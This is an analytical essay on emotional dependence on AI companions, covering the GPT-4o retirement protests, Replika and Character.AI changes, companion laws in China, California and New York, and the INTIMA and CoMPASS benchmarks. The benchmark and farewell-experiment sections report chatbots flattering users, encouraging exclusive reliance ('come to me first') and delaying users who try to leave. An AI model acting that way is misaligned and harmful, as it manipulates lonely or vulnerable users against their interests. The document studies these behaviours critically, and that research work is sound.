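OpenAI made a change of this kind to a general-purpose assistant in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It brought GPT-4o back within days, after protests. The product had kept its name and chat window, but many users found the new model's personality colder. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

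*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described practical reliance, for example in creative work. Some people seemed attached to one particular partner. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one user about a companion they believed could not exist on another model.

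The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what share of ChatGPT's users felt this way. They also mix grief with anger at having no choice. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also talked about rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but they were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Letting people keep the old model might therefore calm much of the protest, but those who eventually lost it might still grieve.

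What these users lost is also unclear. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested complaints that GPT-4o's successors were "cold" and "robotic" by clinically assessing several generations of GPT models, and concluded that empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have been reacting to a change in style, stricter safety rules or unfamiliarity. Because OpenAI changed many things at once, the switch is a poor test of removing any single cue.

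De Freitas reports that Replika users showed stronger signs of loss after the app removed erotic roleplay than ChatGPT users did after the switch to GPT-5. Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language suggesting poor mental health and more often said that the companion's persona had gone completely. As with the surveys, this difference could reflect Replika's design or the people who choose it. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the earlier version.

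Voice is one of the few cases where users reacted to a change in a single obvious cue. Some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI defended ChatGPT's Standard Voice as warm and human, and one complained that with a different voice the companion also seemed not to know about their relationship. Pataranutaporn and colleagues classify 9.13% of the posts about model updates and loss as about voice, or roughly 23 posts. These posts show that a voice can become part of a companion's identity. But the users were comparing one voice with another, so the posts are little evidence of what happens when a company replaces a voice with text.

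### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Between the two removals, it had begun moving some emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had selected. A user could start a chat with GPT-4o and get replies from a different model once the subject became painful.

Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting was heaviest around the model's retirement, even though users had notice this time. The notice may have given people time to organise as well as prepare. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights.

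Practical and emotional reliance often appeared together. Among posts by users who valued GPT-4o's personalised help or a shared history of working together, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship. This makes it harder to separate people who need a capability from those who need a particular partner, and some users may not know which they would miss more.

Posting fell after the retirement, but this doesn't show that people recovered. They might have adjusted, given up on the campaign or moved to another product. Wu also used a language model to sort the posts and reported only preliminary checks of its accuracy, so small differences between the categories mean little.

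### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI banned users under 18 from open-ended chat after the death by suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had used one of its chatbots intensively for months. This went further than changing the chatbots' manner, because the affected users lost the whole companion, as Moxie's users did.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that several users called the ban "absolute hell". There is little other evidence of its effects. The researchers did not measure how common this reaction was, how long it lasted or whether the ban reduced emotional dependence. The ban may have helped many teenagers who never posted about it. It may also have led some of them to switch to products with fewer safeguards, but nobody has counted how many did.

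### Grief and the language people use for a companion

*"Death" of a Chatbot* also examines why people react so differently to similar changes. The researchers read about 800 posts from five Reddit groups, covering model updates, new safety rules and users' own decisions to leave. They counted referring to the chatbot by a personal name, "he" or "she", or words such as "partner" as strong anthropomorphism, and more practical language as mild.

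People who wrote about the AI as if it were human tended to express intense grief, saying that they had cried or were heartbroken. Those who used practical language were more likely to be annoyed, or to ask whether anyone else was having the same problem.

This fits the idea that seeing a chatbot as a person makes losing it hurt more, but the researchers judged anthropomorphism and grief from the same posts. A phrase like "she left me" is evidence of both. The effect could also run the other way, with a deep bond leading people to use the language of relationships.

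The researchers looked for exceptions, such as people who wrote about their chatbot in practical terms but were still distraught. That makes the pattern more credible, although they chose posts to develop a theory rather than to estimate how often each pattern occurs. Their figure of more than 80,000 posts about endings is also uncertain, because a language model flagged 28% of the posts as relevant, while the researchers found only 10% relevant when they read a random sample of 500.

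People's responses also depended on whether they thought the loss was permanent. Those who thought they could get the companion back often tried repeatedly to restore it. One user kept loading archived conversations into a chatbot, expecting that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". For this person, the disruption seems to have become part of the dependence. The researchers say that people who saw the loss as final were more likely to move on, though their summary table lists repeated attempts at repair for this group too.

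Even severe grief does not prove that a user is emotionally dependent on an AI. According to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when companion AIs change or disappear, the available evidence does not establish such dependence as a clinical disorder.

### Where users went

Some users who lose a companion try to move it to another product. One wrote that a companion who began on ChatGPT was "now running in Kindroid", a companion app, and another had partially "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini. Users copy over chat logs, personality descriptions and saved memories. Lai also describes earlier research by Jaime Banks, in which some users tried to recreate their companion on another service after the companion app Soulmate closed.

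These are anecdotes, and the available counts of posts about switching are low. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 2.9% of posts (about 44) in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI mentioned switching platforms, while 3.5% described relationships with AIs on several platforms at once. Wu classified only 2.3% of the #keep4o posts as mainly about alternatives or how to move. Lai noticed relatively few stories about migration, and suggests that people who saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o had no other platform to move it to.

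That explanation may be right for people like Rui's user. But in many of the posts in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, users treat the companion as separate from the company's software and therefore portable. Nobody has measured which view is more common.

The low counts are also weak evidence that people stayed with ChatGPT. Someone who has happily switched to Gemini has little reason to keep posting #keep4o, so a collection of such posts will mostly miss them. Wu also left out replies, where people might exchange advice about moving. The posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI end in August 2025, the month of the switch to GPT-5, so people had little time to move and write about it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which treats that switch as a natural experiment in forced migration, covers only the first 48 hours.

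| Product change | What users lost | Evidence on where they went |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic roleplay | Anecdotes |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | GPT-4o, for a few days | Anecdotes and a few dozen posts about switching |
| ChatGPT, February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | A small share of campaign posts |
| Character.AI's ban for minors | Open-ended chat | None beyond anecdotes |

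*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence that a user's bond with an AI companion could transfer to another chatbot. In the experiment, the researchers asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companion. By the third week, they had begun to see the two more similarly, and how they saw their companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot.

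If people can start to see a generic chatbot much like their AI companion after only three conversations with it, taking one product away may not keep them unattached for long. But people can perceive two chatbots similarly without being attached to both. Participants also still had their own companions, and the study had no comparison group of people without one, so Hwang and colleagues can't tell whether a bond carried over or participants just became familiar with the generic chatbot.

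Sahandi and Banks's participants reported an average of 1.67 companions each, so some who lost one could spend more time with another instead of finding a new product. Wu notes that a November 2024 version of GPT-4o remained available to developers after OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT. A determined user or a small company could build a new interface around that version.

None of these studies measured people's total use of AI before and after a change, so they can't establish whether dependence fell, stayed the same or moved to other AI products. Public data could give a partial answer. Wu cites estimates of ChatGPT's app-store revenue around GPT-4o's launch, and similar estimates of downloads could show whether rival apps grew after GPT-4o was retired, though not whether their new users had come from GPT-4o.

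### Losing a cue and never having had it

All four changes took away something users were used to, so the reactions are evidence of how people respond to losing it. They can't show how attached people would become to a product that had been colder from the start.

Suppose the company behind Maya gives it a robot icon and a neutral tone. A user who has talked to Maya every night for two years may grieve for weeks because the product no longer matches what she remembers. A person who signs up after the change has nothing to miss and may never form as strong a bond. A regulator would think the redesign harmful after looking only at the long-term user, but might see no harm in it after looking only at the new one. Kirk's trial, in which colder models produced less separation distress, is closer to the new user's case.

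Backlash against a redesign is poor evidence of whether the redesign reduces attachment. People can protest because they were already attached, even if new users go on to become less attached than earlier ones. Nobody followed the protesters to see whether they later depended less on AI.

Replika's partial reversal could help separate the two cases. The company offered the earlier version only to people who had joined before 1 February 2023. Those who joined in the first days of February had almost no time to get used to erotic roleplay before it disappeared, and they could not choose to have it back. Comparing them with people who joined in late January might show how much being able to get the feature back affected attachment. The January group would have known their companions slightly longer, but people are unlikely to have timed their sign-up around an unannounced cut-off. The comparison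 would need Replika's own records, and De Freitas and colleagues had only public posts.

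## What this means for companion-product safety guidance

China, California and New York have put laws on companion products into force without waiting for comparisons like that one. Their direct limits on how human a companion may seem apply mainly to minors. For adults, the laws mostly require companies to disclose that a companion is an AI and to respond when a user is in danger. China also bans companies from fostering dependence.

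### What the rules require

China has the broadest rules. Five government agencies issued its Interim Measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that offer no such interaction. Adults may still have companions with faces, names and professed feelings, and the measures encourage companionship services for older people. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if they harm someone's life or health.

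California's first companion law took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. This definition could include general-purpose assistants, where most people who seek company from AI find it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier, stricter version of the bill that required reminders for every user and restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people playing slot machines.

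Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025 but vetoed another that would have restricted children's companions much more. DLA Piper (2025) reports that he thought the vetoed bill might effectively ban children from using conversational chatbots. In September 2026 he signed another law for minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it imposes time limits and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) adds that California will also require developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits.

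New York's first companion law has applied to users of all ages since 5 November 2025. A second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, covers users under 18 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the second law bans 12 categories of unsafe features and requires companies to check users' ages.

The European Union's AI Act is more general. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

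The table sorts the main duties by purpose. It leaves out California's 2026 law.

| Purpose | China | California's 2025 law | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | AI notice for everyone; reminder after every two hours of continuous use | AI notice if a reasonable person would be misled; reminders every three hours for known minors | "Not human" notice when use begins, needed only once a day, and every three hours |
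| Humanlike design | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | None | For minors, no posing as human or claiming a relationship (from 2027) |
| Manipulation | No inducing dependence or obstructing exit | None | For minors, no emotional appeals or flattery (from 2027) |
| Dependence monitoring | Warn users who show signs of dependence | None | None in the 2025 law |
| Crisis response | Intervene, and contact a guardian or emergency contact in serious danger | Refer users to crisis services; report the number of referrals from July 2027 | Refer users to crisis services |
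| End of service | Advance notice where possible | None | None in the 2025 law |

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Lawmakers who require reminders expect people to become less dependent on a chatbot if it keeps telling them that it is not human. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) is an interview with Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University who doubts this. She and Linnea Laestadius, of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, explained their objections in a 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

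People who feel close to chatbots generally already know they are talking to software. Some may confide in a chatbot for that reason, since it won't tease them or turn others at school against them. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could increase the attachment that lawmakers want to reduce.

Repeated reminders that a chatbot is not a person could also hurt people who have no one else to confide in. Campos-Castillo worries that such reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. Her concern comes partly from press coverage of two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots. She accepts that it is unclear whether an interest in alternate realities led to risky chatbot use or outside stress and mental health problems caused both.

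The commentary is an opinion piece that calls for research on reminders, so it can't establish that they do harm. In the small experiment by Warren-Smith and colleagues, people wrote more to the chatbot introduced as a person, which points the other way. But those participants had never used either chatbot before. Someone who has known for two years that Maya is software learns nothing new from a reminder, so it will probably have little effect on their attachment either way. The possible harm to isolated users is a separate matter, and researchers should measure it before more states copy the rule.

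Honesty is a better reason than reducing attachment for telling users that they are talking to an AI. People have an interest in knowing what they are talking to, even if the knowledge doesn't change how they feel. This supports a clear notice at the start, but gives less reason to repeat it every three hours. Campos-Castillo also mentions that companion platforms don't have the legal duties of confidentiality that therapists have, which users may not know. A notice about that could affect what people type.

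The wording of a notice also matters, because a user can accept that Maya is software and still believe that she has feelings. The official text, New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, which does not address that belief. In the interview, Campos-Castillo describes New York's notice as also stating that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the official text does not require this.

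Reminders based on session length will also miss many regular users. Someone who talks to Maya for 20 minutes every night spends about 120 hours a year doing so. In New York, that person would see a notice each night. In China, they would see the basic notice but never the two-hour reminder. An adult in California who could not mistake Maya for a human might see no notice. If a company shows the nightly notice only in New York, researchers could compare its users there with those in neighbouring states.

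### Limits on humanlike design for children

New York's law for minors goes well beyond reminders. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, it bans output such as flattery, emotional appeals, and suggestions that the AI is human or has a personal or professional relationship with the user. The bill's first version, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), even barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" and from using personal information that a child had shared more than twelve hours earlier.

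The evidence supports some of these limits better than others. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with cold models felt somewhat less separation distress than people with warm ones, so restricting claims of friendship and affection should weaken attachment a little. Memory made little difference in that trial, and there is little evidence on the effect of removing the word "I" alone. Mild limits could increase attachment if they only make a very warm model moderately warm, because attachment in the trial peaked at moderate warmth.

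The case for strict limits is much stronger for children than for adults. The month-long trials recruited adults, and children may respond more strongly. In Tsai's study, most of the pupils who looked after a virtual dog believed it had emotions. Limits also interfere less with a product for children, since a homework helper can explain fractions without claiming to love the child. If a company's program tells an eight-year-old it is her friend, it misleads her even if she never becomes attached.

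Common Sense Media helped develop the New York bill, and its fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), presents the bill as a way to stop chatbots from simulating companionship through personification and emotional engagement. There is some reason to worry about children replacing human company with AI. Yang (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. However, some of them may have been describing a passing mood, and we can't tell from the figure which features of AI appealed to them.

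Yang also quotes Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, who thinks children and older people become attached more easily because AI is always available, endlessly patient and compliant. None of these qualities requires a name or a face. Yang gives the example of Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who likes her AI assistant because it never gets impatient when she repeats a question. Removing its humanlike cues would not change that. California's time limits restrict availability, but a teenager who reaches the limit in one app may be able to open another.

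Industry groups opposed the New York bill. Writing for a technology trade association, Sepe (2026) argued in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that the bill's definitions were vague and would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people. He also wanted the bill to cover children under 13 rather than everyone under 18. The association's members have a commercial interest in weaker rules, but the complaint about vagueness is fair. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to make chatbot replies less human, some participants made opposite changes. A list of forbidden claims, such as "I love you" or "I'm your best friend", would be easier to follow than a general ban on seeming human. Sepe's point about age is also reasonable for some features, because a 17-year-old can understand a fictional character in a way that a seven-year-old may not.

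### Expressed need, exclusivity and the right to leave

China's measures require an AI companion to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid it from obstructing them by continuing the interaction. In De Freitas's farewell experiment, the most effective tactic was for the chatbot to hint that it had one more thing to say. China's rules would cover that tactic, but a ban on emotional appeals might miss it.

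Rules about leaving are also comparatively easy to enforce. An inspector can say goodbye to an app 200 times and count the replies that try to delay them. China's measures also forbid companies from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of their service. This ban is harder to enforce because an inspector would need evidence of the company's intent, such as internal targets for how long users stay.

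Guidance could also ban companions from promoting exclusivity, for example by claiming to understand a user better than her friends do. The month-long trials did not test exclusivity separately, so its effect on attachment is unknown. The case for a ban is that a companion that belittles a user's friends directly encourages her to depend on it instead. A companion can have a human face without doing this, for example if it suggests that she phone her sister.

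Delaying users who want to leave and causing distress when a service ends are separate problems, and rules that address one do not solve the other. Suppose one companion product has a robot icon and no name, but tells departing users that an unread insight will expire at midnight. Another, called Maya, has a human face and voice, and says good night when users leave. An inspector who counted humanlike cues would prefer the robot, while one who tested what happens when users leave would prefer Maya. The experiments suggest that the robot would do more to delay departing users, and that Maya's warmth would cause somewhat more distress if the service ended.

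### Detecting dependence and danger

Of the three jurisdictions in the table, only China requires companies to act when an adult seems dependent. Under the final text of its measures, a provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must prominently remind the user that the content comes from AI. A draft went further and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), instructed providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy.

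Detecting dependence is difficult because most users are probably not dependent. Suppose 50 of an app's 1,000 users are dependent, and its detector flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 40 dependent users and 95 others, so only about 30% of those flagged would be dependent. These numbers are invented, but a detector would have the same problem whenever dependence is uncommon. A mistaken flag could do much more harm if the app responds by calling the user's family than if it shows a pop-up.

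The Chinese rule also relies on a weak remedy. The company must identify dependent users, probably by analysing intimate conversations, and then remind them again that Maya is an AI. Offering a planned break or help with contacting a friend might be more useful, though companies would need to test those too. California's annual reports will not provide the missing evidence, because they will cover crisis referrals and related protocols but not dependence.

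Duties to respond to crises are easier to justify and don't depend on any theory of attachment. People tell companions about suicidal thoughts, so a companion should recognise them and direct the person to help. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts to do this. California's new parental alerts and China's emergency contacts go further and could save lives. But a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding or choose a product without one, and regulators should check whether that happens.

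A company could apply limits on humanlike cues so literally that they interfere with crisis response. If it stopped a chatbot from asking about feelings unless the user raised them first, the chatbot might not ask a withdrawn teenager whether she was safe.

### Changing or closing a companion

Among the laws in the table, only China's measures include a specific duty to warn users before a service closes. Such a warning would have helped Moxie's families, but probably not Replika's users in 2023, because the service continued after the company removed erotic roleplay. The measures require providers to set safety requirements for upgrades, but don't specify what a provider must do for users when a companion's personality changes. The protests over GPT-4o's retirement also suggest that advance notice may not be enough.

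China also gives users the right to copy their chat records. Someone who loses a companion may want to keep the records as a memento, but could also use them to rebuild the companion in another product. A company that provides the records out of kindness to grieving users may therefore make it easier for them to move the companion elsewhere.

Enforcement can itself abruptly cut users off from their companions. Levy reports that penalties under New York's law for minors could include shutting down a chatbot and destroying its data. If a court ordered this without a transition period, attached teenagers could lose their companions as suddenly as Moxie's users did.

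Something similar may already have happened in China. Yang reports that three major AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended features that let users create custom agents, including romantic companions and recreations of people who had died. The measures ban virtual partners only for minors, so the companies seem to have gone further than the law required. Yang does not report where the users went, but download figures for rival apps would give a first indication.

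### What developers and benchmarks test

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Outside researchers have also built public benchmarks, which measure how a model responds to users who seem attached but not whether people become attached to it.

The INTIMA benchmark, by Kaffee and colleagues, contains 368 single-message prompts covering 31 kinds of user behaviour, such as naming the AI, declaring love for it or preferring it to people. A reply is classified as reinforcing companionship if, for example, the AI flatters the user, claims to have feelings, encourages the user to stay or presents itself as better than people. A reply is classified as maintaining boundaries if the AI directs the user to other people or resists being treated as human.

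All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. Some replies did both. When a user expressed love, Google's Gemma-3 replied that it doesn't experience things as humans do, but also that the message "brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". A check for disclaimers alone would have passed this reply.

Seeing what happens when a user keeps pushing takes more than a single message, so Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, had a language model play four people in conversations of up to 12 turns. One was Ray, a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk about finding something to do. In some conversations, the simulated user increasingly treated the chatbot as human, became attached to it, or became dependent on it. In others, the user did all three. Control conversations had no such escalation.

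The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were freely available in April 2026. Two other language models scored each reply from 0 (maintains boundaries) to 3 (actively reinforces the behaviour) on seven signals. According to the primary judge, six of the eight models, all except the two Claude models from Anthropic, reinforced the behaviour significantly more when the user escalated in all three ways than in the control conversations.

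The results also suggest that a model can reject human descriptions of itself while encouraging dependence. GPT-5 averaged only 0.15 for accepting such descriptions but 0.71 for reinforcing dependence. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gives ordinary empathy towards a distressed user a 1 on some dependence signals. But one of the highest-scoring replies, from a Grok model, was "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Only the pronouns in this reply are distinctively humanlike, so removing them would leave the encouragement to depend on the model.

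The choice of judge strongly affected the scores. The primary judge, a Claude model, gave 52.4% of replies a 0, while the second, GPT-5.2, gave a 0 to only 8.9%. The judges reached different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, and in seven of those 10 they disagreed on whether escalation had raised or lowered the score. But they ranked the eight models in almost the same order, which makes it less likely that the Claude judge gave Claude models the best scores out of bias. A regulator could therefore use the benchmark to compare models, but should not set a legal limit such as "no more than 0.5".

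Models from the same developer tended to get similar scores regardless of size, which suggests that training choices affect this behaviour and that developers could reduce it. Companion companies would still need to test their finished products, because the instructions that give a model the Maya persona may also change how it responds to a user like Ray.

Nobody yet knows how well a better benchmark score predicts weaker attachment in people. Researchers could test this by running CoMPASS on the five versions of Llama that Kirk and colleagues used. If the versions that produced less separation distress also scored lower, the benchmark would be more useful as an early warning.

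### How to test the removal of Maya's cues

Suppose the company behind Maya removes her name, avatar and emotional language. It keeps the same model, memory and hours of availability, because otherwise it couldn't tell which change caused the results. It also warns existing users about the change and explains it.

The company should run two comparisons. It can randomly assign new users to the old or new version to test whether people become less attached to a product that never had the cues. For existing users, it can measure the effect of losing the cues by randomising the date of the change, with half switching now and half after three months. If the company has enough users, it could add groups that lose only the name, only the avatar or only the emotional language.

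| When | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Two weeks before the change (existing users) or in the first week (new users) | The four markers of attachment, emotional dependence, how much mind users see in Maya, contact with friends, and time spent on Maya and every other AI product |
| First week after the change | Distress, complaints, crisis referrals, and attempts to restore Maya through users' own instructions |
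| Four weeks | Everything from the first row again, plus what users would miss most, including answers from people who have quit |
| Three months | The same, just before the remaining existing users switch |
| Six months | The same, comparing only the two groups of new users |

The company can't tell from Maya's logs how much people use rival products. It could ask participants to submit their phones' weekly usage reports, much as Guingrich and Graziano collected screenshots, and ask separately about use on computers. It could measure separation distress more directly by inviting users who are not at risk to go without Maya for two days, then asking how they felt and where they turned instead.

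People who quit need particular attention because their leaving can lower the average attachment score even if nobody feels any differently. Suppose 1,000 users start with an average score of 52. The 200 most attached average 80, and the other 800 average 45. If those 200 leave because of the redesign, the average among the remaining users falls to 45. This apparent fall of 7 points is larger than the effect of warmth on separation distress in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

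The next table shows the pattern that each outcome would produce, compared with users who still have the old version.

| Measure | Reduction | No effect | Relocation to another feature | Relocation to another product | Relocation to practical reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attachment to the redesigned product | Lower | Same | Same | Lower | Lower |
| Difficulty going without AI | Lower | Same | Same | Same | Same |
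| Time on this product | Same or lower | Same | Same | Lower | Same |
| Time on rival products | Same or lower | Same | Same | Higher | Same |
| What users would miss most | Nothing much | Maya's personality | Its memory or availability | A companion elsewhere | Help with messages and decisions |

Only the last row distinguishes no effect from attachment moving to another feature. Usage figures for Maya alone can also mislead. If average time on Maya falls from seven hours a week to three while time on rivals rises from one hour to five, the company will see a fall of more than half, but total use will still be eight hours.

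The company should also decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter. If it chooses anything under 3 points, it would need about 1,500 people in each group to rule out a larger difference, assuming scores vary as much as in the earlier calculations.

The plain version might reduce attachment among new users but distress existing users and lead them to switch to a rival. In that case, the company could give the plain version to new users and let existing users keep Maya or change gradually. Before it sees any results, it should also set the level of distress at which it will pause the change.
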